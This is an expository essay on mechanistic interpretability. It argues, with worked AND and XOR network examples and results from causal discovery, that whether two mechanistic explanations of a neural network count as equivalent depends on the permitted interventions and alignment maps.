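# When Two Mechanistic Explanations of a Neural Network Are Equivalent: The Role of the Permitted Interventions

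## Neural networks as causal models, and the question of competing explanations

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network describes the steps by which the network turns an input into an output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for such explanations, can read every number inside a trained network, change any of them and run the network again. But a person cannot follow a long list of numbers, so researchers usually propose a short algorithm and try to show by experiment that the network carries it out.

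More than one explanation often fits the experimental results equally well. Two algorithms may fit the same network, or one algorithm may fit it in two places. The network may have several correct descriptions, or the experiments may have been too few or too coarse to rule out the wrong one. Telling these cases apart depends on what researchers decide beforehand about which changes to the network to allow and which network states represent each step of the algorithm.

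### The network as a causal model

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer and, in most networks, applies a simple nonlinear function to that sum. It then passes on the result, called its activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so a given input always produces the same activations.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. A trained network fits this definition, with its activations as the variables and the arithmetic of each neuron as the mechanism. Researchers know this causal model exactly, including every weight, whereas in economics or medicine the causal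 model is itself a conjecture. They still lack a simpler model of the network in terms that a person can use.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a network small enough to check by hand. It computes the logical AND of two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is 0 or 1. There are two hidden neurons and one output neuron, with no nonlinear function between them:

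H1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

H2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

O = H1 + H2 − 1.8

The network's answer is true (T) when O is above zero and false (F) otherwise. The odd-looking weights are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees.

| Input [x1, x2] | H1 | H2 | O | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | F |
| [0, 1] | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | F |
| [1, 0] | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | F |
| [1, 1] | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | T |

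An intervention changes part of a causal model and lets the rest run as before. A *hard intervention* replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, so the variable no longer depends on anything upstream. For example, on the input [0, 1], holding H1 at 1.34 instead of −0.34 raises O from −1.20 to 0.48 and flips the answer from F to T. The definition allows this even though no input gives H1 the value 1.34.

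An *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching, fixes a neuron at the activation it had in another run of the same network. The experimenter runs the network on a "source" input, records the neuron's activation, then runs the network on a "base" input with the neuron held at that value. With base [0, 1] and source [1, 1], patching H1 changes it from −0.34 to 0.60, while H2 keeps its base value of 0.94. The output is then 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.80 = −0.26, so the answer is F.

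### Matching the network to an algorithm

The obvious algorithm for AND copies its two inputs, P and Q, into two intermediate variables, V1 and V2, and outputs T only if V1 and V2 are both T. This algorithm is also a causal model, and it allows the same kinds of intervention. For example, one can hold V1 at T and observe the output. An algorithm in this role is called a *high-level model*.

To compare the two models, we need an *alignment map*, a function from network states to values of the high-level variables. The map is easy to define for the inputs and output: an input of 1 is T, an input of 0 is F, and an O above zero is T. For the intermediate variables, we have to propose a pairing, and the natural first proposal pairs H1 with V1 and H2 with V2. The method in *Causal Abstraction* then gives each activation the value that its paired high-level variable has on the same input. V1 is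 T on the inputs [1, 0] and [1, 1], where H1 is 0.94 and 0.60, so those two activations count as T, while 0 and −0.34 count as F. If two inputs gave the same activation but different values of V1, the method would fail and the alignment would be wrong. The algorithm and the map together make up a *candidate explanation*.

The test of a candidate is whether two routes lead to the same place. Write N[i](x) for the state of the network on input x under intervention i, A[j](y) for the state of the algorithm on input y under intervention j, and τ for the alignment map. The condition is

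τ(N[i](x)) = A[τ(i)](τ(x)).

On the left side of the equation, the experimenter intervenes in the network and translates the result. On the right, the experimenter translates the input and the intervention first, then runs the algorithm. If the two sides are equal for every input and intervention under consideration, the operations commute, and the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network under that map. The general theory in *Causal Abstraction* uses a second map, ω, for interventions, because they can't always be translated the same way as states.

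The AND network fails this test under the neuron-by-neuron map. With base [F, T] and V1 taken from source [T, T], the algorithm computes "T and T" and outputs T, but the network outputs F, as computed above. They disagree because the map labels both 0.94 and 0.60 as "T". When H2 is 0.94, the output is positive only if H1 exceeds 0.86, which 0.94 does and 0.60 does not.

A single failure rules out exact abstraction, but real networks rarely pass exactly, so researchers use a graded score. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Four bases and four sources make sixteen pairs for H1, and fifteen of them match, for an IIA of 94 percent. This score overstates the fit. Four of the pairs use the same input as base and source, so they test only ordinary accuracy, and a high-level model that always output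 F would match on thirteen of the sixteen. IIA is also weaker than exact abstraction because it compares only outputs, whereas the commuting condition covers every high-level variable.

Geiger and colleagues propose changing the map for this network. They treat H1 and H2 as coordinates in a plane and rotate the axes to undo the 20-degree tilt in the weights. The new coordinates, Y1 and Y2, equal x1 and x2 exactly. When Y1 and Y2 are paired with V1 and V2, swapping Y1 instead of H1 makes all sixteen pairs match. The network and the algorithm are the same as before, so the first result was an artefact of looking at single neurons. The same paper introduces a method that finds such rotations by gradient descent. The method reaches an IIA of 100 percent on a network trained to classify whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, where the relation is either "same" or "different".

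Exhaustive checking is possible only for toy networks. For a hand-built network that does this pair-comparison task with three shapes, *Causal Abstraction* counts 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. A language model has too many possible input texts to check them all, so researchers can only sample. The IIA is then an estimate that depends on how often each kind of intervention appears in the sample.

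### Explanation as answers to what-if questions

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, provides a philosophical basis for judging explanations by interventions. He holds that to explain something is to answer a range of questions about what would have happened had things been different. For example, the textbook derivation from Coulomb's law explains the strength of the electric field around a long charged wire. It also gives the strength for a denser charge or a greater distance, and the same method works for a wire bent into a circle. The derivation also shows that the field is the same whether the wire is copper or iron. By contrast, a falling barometer lets one predict a storm but does not explain it, because moving the dial by hand does not cause a storm.

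The changes that matter are therefore interventions, which for Woodward are changes to one variable that reach the effect, if at all, only through that variable. The content of a causal claim lies in what it implies about interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with two pairs of equations. The first pair is Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V, where U and V stand for outside influences. Substituting for Y in the second equation gives Z = dX + W, with d = b + ac and W = cU + V. Replacing the original equation for Z with this one gives a second pair with exactly the same solutions, so we cannot distinguish the pairs by observing X, Y and Z. They still differ as causal claims, because only the first pair implies that intervening on Y changes Z.

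### When two explanations both pass

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) apply this view to networks in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They hold that an algorithm explains a network's behaviour by identifying what makes a difference to it and what would happen under manipulation. Woodward requires an explanatory generalisation to hold under some class of interventions on the conditions it cites, which leaves considerable freedom in choosing the interventions. The account also does not obviously favour one level of description. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, observes that its early versions count high-level explanations as explanatory but appear to give no reason for ranking them above fine-grained physical ones.

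Two candidate explanations of the AND network tie, each with an IIA of 100 percent. They use the same algorithm but different maps, one rotating the axes by 20 degrees and the other by 15. With the 15-degree rotation, the algorithm still matches the network on all sixteen pairs, though the narrowest case, base [0, 1] with source [1, 1], gives O = 0.02, just above zero.

One response is that the tie is a fact about the network. If only the answer T or F matters, a range of directions in the hidden layer can serve as V1, and there is no point in asking which one is the true one. The opposite response is that the test discarded evidence. In the algorithm, a V1 that is T has the same effect whether the source was [1, 0] or [1, 1]. With base [0, 1], the 20-degree map matches this exactly, because both sources give an O of 0.08. Under the 15-degree map, they give 0.12 and 0.02. A researcher can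 therefore break the tie by recording the value of O instead of only its sign.

Other ties arise because nobody ran the experiment that would distinguish the explanations. The neuron-by-neuron map fails on one of the sixteen pairs. A researcher who tried ten of them at random would miss that pair three times in eight and report a perfect score for a wrong explanation.

Méloux and colleagues found many competing explanations even in very small networks. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues, which states that a network meeting some mild conditions implements every algorithm for its task if any function may serve as an alignment map. A claim that two explanations are equally good is therefore incomplete until it names the admissible maps and the *permitted interventions*, the stated set of interventions, including inputs, over which an explanation must predict correctly.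 It remains disputed whether there is a right choice of maps and interventions, so that a tie under that choice would be a property of the network itself.

### Explanatory degeneracy and redundancy

Such a tie is a case of *explanatory degeneracy*, in which several different explanations fit one network, and not merely because the tests were weak. Biologists use "degeneracy" for something else. In *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, it means the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function, as sails and oars both move a boat. *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness in biological systems, contrasts this with redundancy, in which identical parts do identical work, like a boat's twin engines. Biologists do not always separate the two terms, and *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* lists "functional redundancy"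 among the other names for degeneracy.

Here, *redundancy* means that different parts of a neural network can do the same job, so that one takes over when another fails. It is a property of the network itself, whereas explanatory degeneracy concerns how many descriptions fit the network. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes a further case, in which two simulated neuronal networks with quite different ion channels and synapses produce the same rhythm. Although the two networks share a behaviour, each might still have a single correct explanation.

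Ties and redundancy can occur separately. The AND network is not redundant, since holding either hidden neuron at zero changes its answer to [1, 1] from T to F, yet the 15-degree and 20-degree maps tie on every interchange intervention. A network made of two copies of the AND circuit, with a final output of T if either copy gives T, is redundant because disabling one copy changes no answer. If we test only whether one copy is enough on its own, two rival explanations pass, one for each copy. But an explanation that includes both copies also predicts what happens when the first fails, when the second fails and when both fail, and neither rival can match it on all three.

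## How equivalence depends on the permitted interventions

On the AND network, the neuron-by-neuron map and the 20-degree map tie on fifteen of the sixteen swaps of V1. The remaining swap, with base [0, 1] and source [1, 1], refutes the neuron-by-neuron map. The two explanations therefore count as equivalent only if the list of experiments leaves out that swap.

### A definition

Let *I* be the set of permitted interventions. Each member of *I* is an experiment, which consists of an input and a change to the network (possibly none). To get a candidate's prediction for an experiment, we translate the input and the change through the candidate's map τ, run its algorithm A and read off the outcome. The experimenter chooses which outcome to record. Here it is the network's final answer, because candidates all predict it even when their intermediate variables differ.

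Two candidates are *equivalent relative to I* if they predict the same outcome for every experiment in *I*. A candidate *passes I* if its predictions match what the network does in all of them. Let *T* be a class of alignment maps, such as all maps that read one neuron at a time, or all rotations of the hidden layer. Write S(*I*, *T*) for the set of candidates that pass *I* with a map from *T*.

Two candidates that both pass *I* are equivalent relative to *I*, because both match the network. Two candidates can also be equivalent without passing, if they make the same wrong predictions.

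One way to choose *I* is to limit the cost of the interventions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) starts from a family of admissible interventions, which specifies what an experimenter may manipulate, how many variables at once, and which results are visible. It assigns each intervention a cost that grows with its distance from the observed situation. Two models are equivalent at radius *r* if they produce the same results under every admissible intervention that costs at most *r*. As *r* rises, groups of equivalent models can split but never merge. An experimenter limited to radius *r* can at best identify the group that contains the true model, because no experiment within that limit distinguishes the group's members.

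### Adding interventions removes candidates, adding maps admits them

Both effects follow from the definition in a few lines.

*More interventions.* If *I* is a subset of *I′*, then S(*I′*, *T*) is a subset of S(*I*, *T*). A candidate that passes *I′* predicts correctly for every experiment in *I′*, which includes every experiment in *I*, so it also passes *I*. For the same reason, two candidates that are equivalent under *I′*, meaning that they agree throughout *I′*, are also equivalent under *I*.

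Allowing more maps never excludes a candidate that already passes, so if *T* is a subset of *T′*, then S(*I*, *T*) is a subset of S(*I*, *T′*). A candidate that passes *I* with a map from *T* can keep that map, which also belongs to *T′*. It still passes because passing depends only on its algorithm, its map and the experiments, and none of these has changed.

Permitting more interventions can reduce the number of surviving explanations, while permitting more maps can increase it. On the AND network with all sixteen swaps, the AND algorithm fails under either way of pairing single neurons with V1 and V2, but it passes with a range of rotations once we allow them as maps. If we permit more interventions and more maps at the same time, we cannot say in advance whether the number of surviving explanations will rise or fall.

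Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, fix an algorithm and ask which networks implement it under a given class of alignment maps. Enlarging the class or loosening the standard of accuracy can add implementations but never remove any. If any amount of error were acceptable, every algorithm would count as an interpretation of every network. They call two algorithms equivalent when the sets of networks that implement them are the same or nearly the same. Unlike S(*I*, *T*), which concerns rival explanations of one network, this relation compares algorithms across many networks, but it too is undefined until the class of maps is specified.

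### Two ways to dissolve a tie

A tie can end when a new intervention refutes one of the candidates, as the sixteenth swap did. By the argument above, a refuted candidate stays refuted no matter which experiments are added, as long as the old ones stay in the set.

A tie between two candidates can also end because they turn out to be the same explanation. Suppose we rewrite the AND algorithm with variables W1 and W2, where W1 is true exactly when V1 is false and W2 is true exactly when V2 is false. The new algorithm returns true only if W1 and W2 are both false. Setting V1 to true and setting W1 to false are the same change to the network, so the old and new candidates agree on every experiment in every possible *I*. Anyone who accepts relabelling as a form of translation will count them as one explanation. How much more than relabelling a translation may do is a separate question.

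These two outcomes call for different evidence. Experiments that disable several parts at once, or that put the network into states no input produces, can refute a candidate. Theorems about translating one set of variables into another can show that two candidates are the same. Results on richer alignment maps show how many candidates join S(*I*, *T*) when *T* grows, but they don't by themselves show whether the added candidates are wrong, redescriptions of existing ones, or distinct explanations.

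### The precedent in causal discovery

Causal discovery, the field that infers cause and effect from data, ran into this relativity decades ago. Researchers there draw a causal model as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and no loops. Consider three graphs on the variables A, B and C:

A→B→C, A←B←C and A←B→C.

In the graphs A→B→C, A←B←C and A←B→C, A and C are generally correlated, but the correlation disappears once we know B. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) shows that all three graphs can describe the same probability distributions. By Bayes' rule, P(a)·P(b|a) and P(b)·P(a|b) both equal the joint probability of A and B, so reversing the arrow between A and B in A→B→C doesn't change which distributions the graph can describe. In a fourth graph, A→B←C, A and C are instead independent until we learn B. The paper proves that two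 graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same "head-to-head" points, where arrows from two unlinked variables meet.

In their abstract, Verma and Pearl call two causal models equivalent if no experiment could distinguish them. But their formal definition compares only the probability distributions that the models describe, so it permits only passive observation.

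Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, explicitly specify the set of permitted interventions. Forcing a variable to a chosen value removes every arrow that points into it, so only its effects respond. Such interventions distinguish the three graphs as follows.

| Graph | Force A | Force B | Force C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B→C | B and C respond | only C responds | nothing responds |
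| A←B←C | nothing responds | only A responds | A and B respond |
| A←B→C | nothing responds | A and C respond | nothing responds |

The three graphs are equivalent under observation alone. Adding an intervention on A distinguishes A→B→C from the other two, which remain equivalent. Adding an intervention on B instead distinguishes all three. Hauser and Bühlmann prove that, in general, two graphs are equivalent relative to a family of interventions if they are equivalent under observation and if, for each intervention, they link the same pairs of variables after the cutting.

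Which variables are intervened on can matter more than how many. For a chain of ten variables, observation alone cannot distinguish between ten graphs, one for each variable that could be the source from which all the arrows lead away. Intervening on the fifth variable narrows these to one, four or five graphs, depending on where the source is. Intervening on the first variable leaves nine, unless it is the source, in which case only one remains.

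The result about adding interventions does not extend to replacing observation with intervention, as an example from Hauser and Bühlmann shows. Suppose an experimenter sets the value of one of two variables, X1, in every run and never observes the undisturbed system. If the other variable, X2, does not respond, there may be no link between the two, or X2 may cause X1. Plain observation would have distinguished these cases, since only a link produces a correlation. Replacing observation with a seemingly stronger test can therefore make some explanations indistinguishable, even if it separates others. To rule this out, Hauser and Bühlmann require that every variable be left alone in at least one experiment.

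What such experiments can show depends on which variables the experimenter can change. *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (2013) describes two models that no experiment on the variables *x*, *y* and *z* can distinguish, although an experiment that also intervenes on *u* and *v* would reveal that *x* is a direct cause of *z*. The paper argues that such cases make interventionist accounts of causation less appealing, because these accounts do not state their other assumptions. This worry is weaker for neural networks, because researchers know the wiring and can change any part of it. They are still unsure which algorithm describes the network and how that algorithm maps onto the wiring, and a narrow *I* can still fail to distinguish between the candidates.

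### An explanation that credits the wrong input

Frederik Hytting Jørgensen gives a five-variable example in *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*. The low-level model has inputs X1 and X2, intermediate variables X3 and X4, and output X5. The values he computes are consistent with X3 copying X1, X4 copying X2, and X5 copying X3. Nothing depends on X4, so X1 alone determines the output.

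The high-level model is a chain, Y1→Y2→Y3, in which each variable copies the one before. The obvious map pairs Y1 with X1, Y2 with X3, and Y3 with X5. Jørgensen changes only the first pair, matching Y1 with X2. Under this map, the chain amounts to the claim that X2 causes the output.

The only permitted inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X1 and X2 are always equal. One can also set Y2 to 0 or 1, which the map translates into setting X3. The table lists these six experiments, followed by three more on the input (1, 0).

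| Input (X1, X2) | Change | Network state (X1, X2, X3, X4, X5) | Translated state (X2, X3, X5) | Chain's prediction (Y1, Y2, Y3) | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | yes |
| (0, 0) | X3 set to 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | yes |
| (0, 0) | X3 set to 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | yes |
| (1, 1) | none | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | yes |
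| (1, 1) | X3 set to 0 | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | yes |
| (1, 1) | X3 set to 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | yes |
| (1, 0) | none | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | **no** |
| (1, 0) | X3 set to 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | yes |
| (1, 0) | X3 set to 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | yes |

The wrong explanation passes all six permitted experiments on every variable, not only on the output. It fails on the input (1, 0). The obvious map passes on that input too, since it translates the state to (1, 1, 1), which is what the chain predicts.

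Even on the input (1, 0), the two experiments that set X3 do not reveal the error. The error is in what feeds X3, and setting X3 cuts that connection. Setting X4 would not help either, because the map does not use X4 and nothing depends on X4. A researcher could add many interventions inside this network without distinguishing the two explanations, as long as X1 and X2 are always equal.

A commenter on the post objects that the explanation only needs to state the condition under which it holds, x1 = x2. The commenter argues that networks often learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and break on contrived ones, and that we still want to explain the typical case. Jørgensen answers that adding the condition would guarantee correct predictions but would not make the chain a good account of the mechanism, even on those two inputs. He thinks mechanistic interpretability researchers should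 first find out how a network computes and then use that knowledge to predict what it does on new inputs.

His intuition about the mechanism is hard to dispute, but it relies on experiments outside the permitted set. Saying that X1 matters and X2 does not is a claim about what would happen if one changed while the other stayed fixed, which is the input (1, 0) or (0, 1). Seeing in the wiring that no arrow leads from X2 to X5 also implies the results of experiments that nobody has run, because *Causal Abstraction* defines one variable as a parent of another if changing the first, with the rest held at some setting, can change the second. The commenter's condition accurately reflects what the six experiments support, but under it "which input matters?" has no answer, and answering that question requires permitting more interventions.

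### The same tie in trained networks

Khanzadeh and colleagues built an image task with the same structure. Each image shows three handwritten digits, each with a hue between green and red. One digit is a pointer. If it is below 5, it selects the left of the other two; otherwise, it selects the right. The correct answer is whether the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training images, large digits are close to red and small ones close to green, so a network can solve the task by shape or by hue.

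Convolutional networks (a standard type for images) trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers edited a single digit so that its hue and size no longer had to match, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based ones in 26 percent of cases, because the networks had learned to use hue. More images of the original kind could not have shown this, for the same reason that more runs on (0, 0) and (1, 1) cannot distinguish X1 from X2. When one digit in ten had a random hue during training, the error on edited images fell to 3 percent as the training set grew.

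To find out which explanation fits a given network, the researchers choose a permitted edit on which the remaining candidates disagree, run it, and discard the candidates that predicted wrongly. They stop when the predictions of any two remaining candidates differ by no more than a set tolerance on every edit within the budget. This took 13.6 edits per image on average. In all 1,728 runs where the true explanation was among the candidates, the remaining candidates predicted the network's output to within the tolerance on every permitted edit, though they could still differ from one another on edits beyond the budget.

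In three further networks, every candidate was wrong in the same way. Each network had a unit that seemed to carry the pointer's value, and in every candidate this unit selected left or right. But the selection ran through a separate pathway, and setting the unit changed nothing. The procedure looks only for disagreements among candidates, and they all agreed about this unit. With interventions on the unit permitted and a large budget, 97 percent of runs ended with agreement on something false. Twenty random permitted interventions exposed 69 percent of these cases. So equivalence relative to *I*, even when rigorously established, is no evidence that any of the equivalent candidates passes *I*.

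### When a candidate makes no prediction

Candidates often make no prediction for some experiments, although the definition has assumed that they predict something for every one. In *Causal Abstraction*, an alignment assigns groups of neurons to high-level variables, and it translates a change to the network only if the change fixes whole groups. When researchers build the alignment from interchange interventions, it also covers only activations that some input produces. For example, if we hold H1 at 1.34 in the AND network, the network still produces an output, but the neuron-by-neuron map does not determine whether V1 is true or false, so the candidate makes no prediction.

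*Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, John Wentworth's review of work by Beckers and Halpern, states the usual policy that the two models should agree "in cases where they both make a prediction". Beckers and Halpern's most general definition therefore includes a set of supported interventions. But if an explanation isn't penalized for failing to make predictions, it can pass by making very few. For example, an algorithm for AND with no variables between its inputs and output has no counterpart for any change to the hidden layer, so it passes any *I*, however large, made up of ordinary inputs and hidden-layer interventions.

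Missing predictions can also stop agreement from being an equivalence relation. Suppose that for some experiment one candidate predicts true, another makes no prediction, and a third predicts false. If we compare candidates only where both make a prediction, the second agrees with the first and the third, although those two contradict each other. We can fix this by counting "no prediction" as a result, so that two candidates are equivalent only if they make predictions for the same experiments and those predictions agree. Both results about enlarging *I* and *T* hold whether we count a missing prediction as a pass or a failure, as long as we do so consistently.

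*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) sets out a stricter definition, in which an algorithm is a *strong* abstraction of a network if every intervention on the algorithm is allowed. Each step in the algorithm must then correspond to something we can change in the network. This rules out algorithms with steps that nobody can test, but the algorithm with no intermediate steps still meets the definition.

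### The map decides which interventions we can describe

The standard definitions tie *I* and *T* together, because the map for states also fixes the map for interventions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* defines the intervention map uniquely from the state map, and Geiger and colleagues derive both from a single alignment. Changing the state map therefore also changes which interventions on the network the algorithm can describe.

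For example, in the swap with base [0, 1] and source [1, 1], giving V1 its source value under the neuron-by-neuron map changes only H1, and the network outputs false. Under the 20-degree map, it changes the rotated coordinate Y1 from 0 to 1 and leaves Y2 at 1. This changes both neurons, setting H1 to 0.60 and H2 to 1.28, and the network outputs true.

Changing H1 alone gives the hidden state (0.60, 0.94), whose rotated coordinates under the 20-degree map are about 0.88 and 0.68. On actual inputs these coordinates are always 0 or 1, so the map has no label for this state. The experiment therefore refutes the neuron-by-neuron map but does not test the 20-degree map.

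"Swap V1" therefore refers to a different physical change under each map. When two maps both score 100 percent, each has passed its own tests, and the two sets of tests may share few experiments. Two candidates that pass different tests need not be equivalent relative to any shared *I*. To compare them fairly, a researcher has to list the interventions as changes to neurons and record which ones each map can translate. The result about adding maps still holds, because a candidate's own tests stay the same when we admit other maps.

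### Agreement up to a tolerance

With a graded score such as IIA, researchers accept a candidate if its score clears a threshold. *Causal Abstraction* allows for this by counting the algorithm as an approximate abstraction if a chosen measure of similarity exceeds a cutoff. Agreement of this kind is not transitive, so A can agree with B, and B with C, while A and C do not agree.

The sixteen swaps of H1 contain an example. The AND algorithm matches the network on 94 percent of them under the neuron-by-neuron map, and the model that always answers false matches it on 81 percent. Both therefore meet an 80 percent threshold for agreement with the network. But they are not equivalent to each other by the same threshold, because the AND algorithm answers true on four of the sixteen swaps and so matches the constant model on only twelve, or 75 percent.

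In Sun and Toneva's framework, if one algorithm is within ε of a second and the second is within ε of a third, the first and third are only guaranteed to be within 2ε of each other. Agreement within a tolerance therefore does not sort candidates into separate groups, and a network may have no definite number of different explanations. Khanzadeh and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring every pair of surviving candidates to agree within the tolerance.

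A threshold on an average score also breaks the rule that adding interventions only removes candidates. Without the four swaps that use the same input as base and source, the neuron-by-neuron map scores eleven out of twelve, or 92 percent, and fails a threshold of 93 percent. With them it scores 94 percent and passes. Scoring each candidate by its worst error restores the rule, because an added intervention cannot reduce the worst error. *Causal Abstraction* mentions a proposal of this kind. But a single very unlikely intervention can then rule out a useful explanation. A commenter on Wentworth's review argues for weighting interventions by how likely they are, because a theory of a room's temperature need not cover the case where someone freezes one half and burns the other so that the average stays the same.

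The weights can then determine the result. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each test took two images, swapped each retained hidden unit between them with probability *p*, and compared the predictions of the simplified and original networks. One version kept the 256 units whose activity varied most, and another merged units down to the same number. These two versions matched the original 99.0 and 98.4 percent of the time at *p* = 0.1, which swaps about 26 units, but only 68.9 and 55.9 percent at *p* = 0.5, which swaps about 128. None of the twelve simplified versions came near 90 percent at *p* = 0.5.

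Both settings allow the same interventions, because every combination of units has some chance of being swapped in each. Only the probabilities of those interventions differ, yet the two explanations did well and nearly tied at one setting, but did poorly and were clearly separated at the other. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several distributions, from weak interventions to strong ones.

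## What stronger tests remove and what they reveal

In a network with only a few neurons, a researcher can list every candidate explanation and count how many pass a test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports doing this for networks trained on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had only one explanation that passed the strictest test. The interventions each test permitted determine how far this result reflects the networks themselves.

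### Three tests of an XOR network

The researchers' main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's neurons and connections. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

They then asked what the neurons in each perfect circuit compute. An interpretation assigns every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and passes if the gates are consistent with the activations recorded on the XOR inputs. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

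A separate search started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could carry their intermediate variables, requiring an IIA of 100 percent for every variable. It found mappings for both algorithms, 159 in total, not counting those subsumed by others.

| Test | Permitted interventions | What passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | For each circuit, delete everything outside it | 85 circuits |
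| Interpretation | None | 535.8 interpretations per circuit, on average |
| Mapping | Interchange interventions on one high-level variable at a time | 159 mappings for two algorithms |

The circuit test applies just one intervention to each circuit, and each circuit gets a different one, so the 85 circuits have passed 85 different experiments. Passing shows that a circuit's neurons are enough to compute XOR when nothing else is running. It doesn't show what happens in the intact network when one of those neurons fails or takes another value. Experiments that test this could distinguish between the circuits.

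The interpretation test is weaker still, because it only reads activations. For a second XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In two of them, one first-layer neuron computes NAND (true unless both inputs are 1) and another computes NOR (true only if both are 0). A later neuron computes the OR of these two neurons in one interpretation and copies the NAND neuron in the other. The two interpretations of the later neuron disagree only when NAND is false and NOR is true, which no input can produce. An experimenter can produce this combination by setting the NAND neuron to its value on input [1, 1] and the NOR neuron to its value on [0, 0].

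Most of the 24 interpretations differ only in this way. If we compare only the values they assign on actual inputs, they reduce to six. These six differ in where they place the boundary between activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1. Interchange interventions can test this boundary too, because activations with the same label should have the same effect.

This second network had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations between them. Only four of 56 XOR formulas passed the mapping test, with twelve mappings in all. Some of this difference arises because the two searches cover different kinds of candidate, rather than from the interchange interventions. Counting twelve mappings also overstates the disagreement. The four formulas form two pairs, and the formulas within each pair differ only in swapping true and false for their intermediate variables, so relabelling reduces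 the twelve mappings to six.

### Changing two variables at once

Each of the study's IIA experiments changes only one high-level variable, so none of them tests joint interventions. The published results still imply how one joint intervention would turn out.

Call the three neurons in the second network's first hidden layer a, b and c. One of the four formulas computes XOR as "OR and NAND", and two mappings pass for it. Both read NAND from b, but one reads OR from a and the other reads OR from c. Consider the following two experiments:

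- Run the input [0, 0] and take a's value from [0, 1]. The mapping that reads OR from a predicts true. Since it passed every swap, the network must answer true.
- Run the input [0, 1] and take the values of b and c from [0, 0]. The hidden layer is now in the same state as before, so the network again answers true. But the mapping that reads OR from c predicts false, because it takes OR to be false.

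The same argument with a and c exchanged refutes the other mapping. Both mappings scored 100 percent on single swaps but fail when the two variables change together.

A network built by hand computes XOR from three values. E1 and E2 each equal 1 if at least one input is 1 and 0 otherwise, and Z is the number of inputs that are 0. The network outputs true when E1 + E2 + Z is above 2.5. NAND is true when Z is at least 1. We can read OR from E1, from E2 or from the two together, and all three maps survive every single swap. The table shows what happens when the network runs on the input [0, 1] with values taken from [0, 0].

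| OR read from | Variables swapped | E1 | E2 | Z | Sum | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | F | F |
| E1 | OR and NAND | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | **T** | **F** |
| E2 | OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | F | F |
| E2 | OR and NAND | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | **T** | **F** |
| E1 and E2 | OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | F | F |
| E1 and E2 | OR and NAND | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | F | F |

Only the map that takes OR from both neurons passes the joint swap, and it also passes every other joint swap. The larger set of interventions has ruled out two explanations based on one neuron each, leaving the one based on both. Another experiment would be needed to determine whether a and c together would pass in the trained network.

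### Larger networks and more tasks

The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the two hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing, and the circuit figures are lower bounds because the researchers skipped the densest circuits.

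The researchers expected a network trained on several logic gates at once to use its neurons more economically, leaving fewer ways to explain each task. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, but did not change significantly from four to six.

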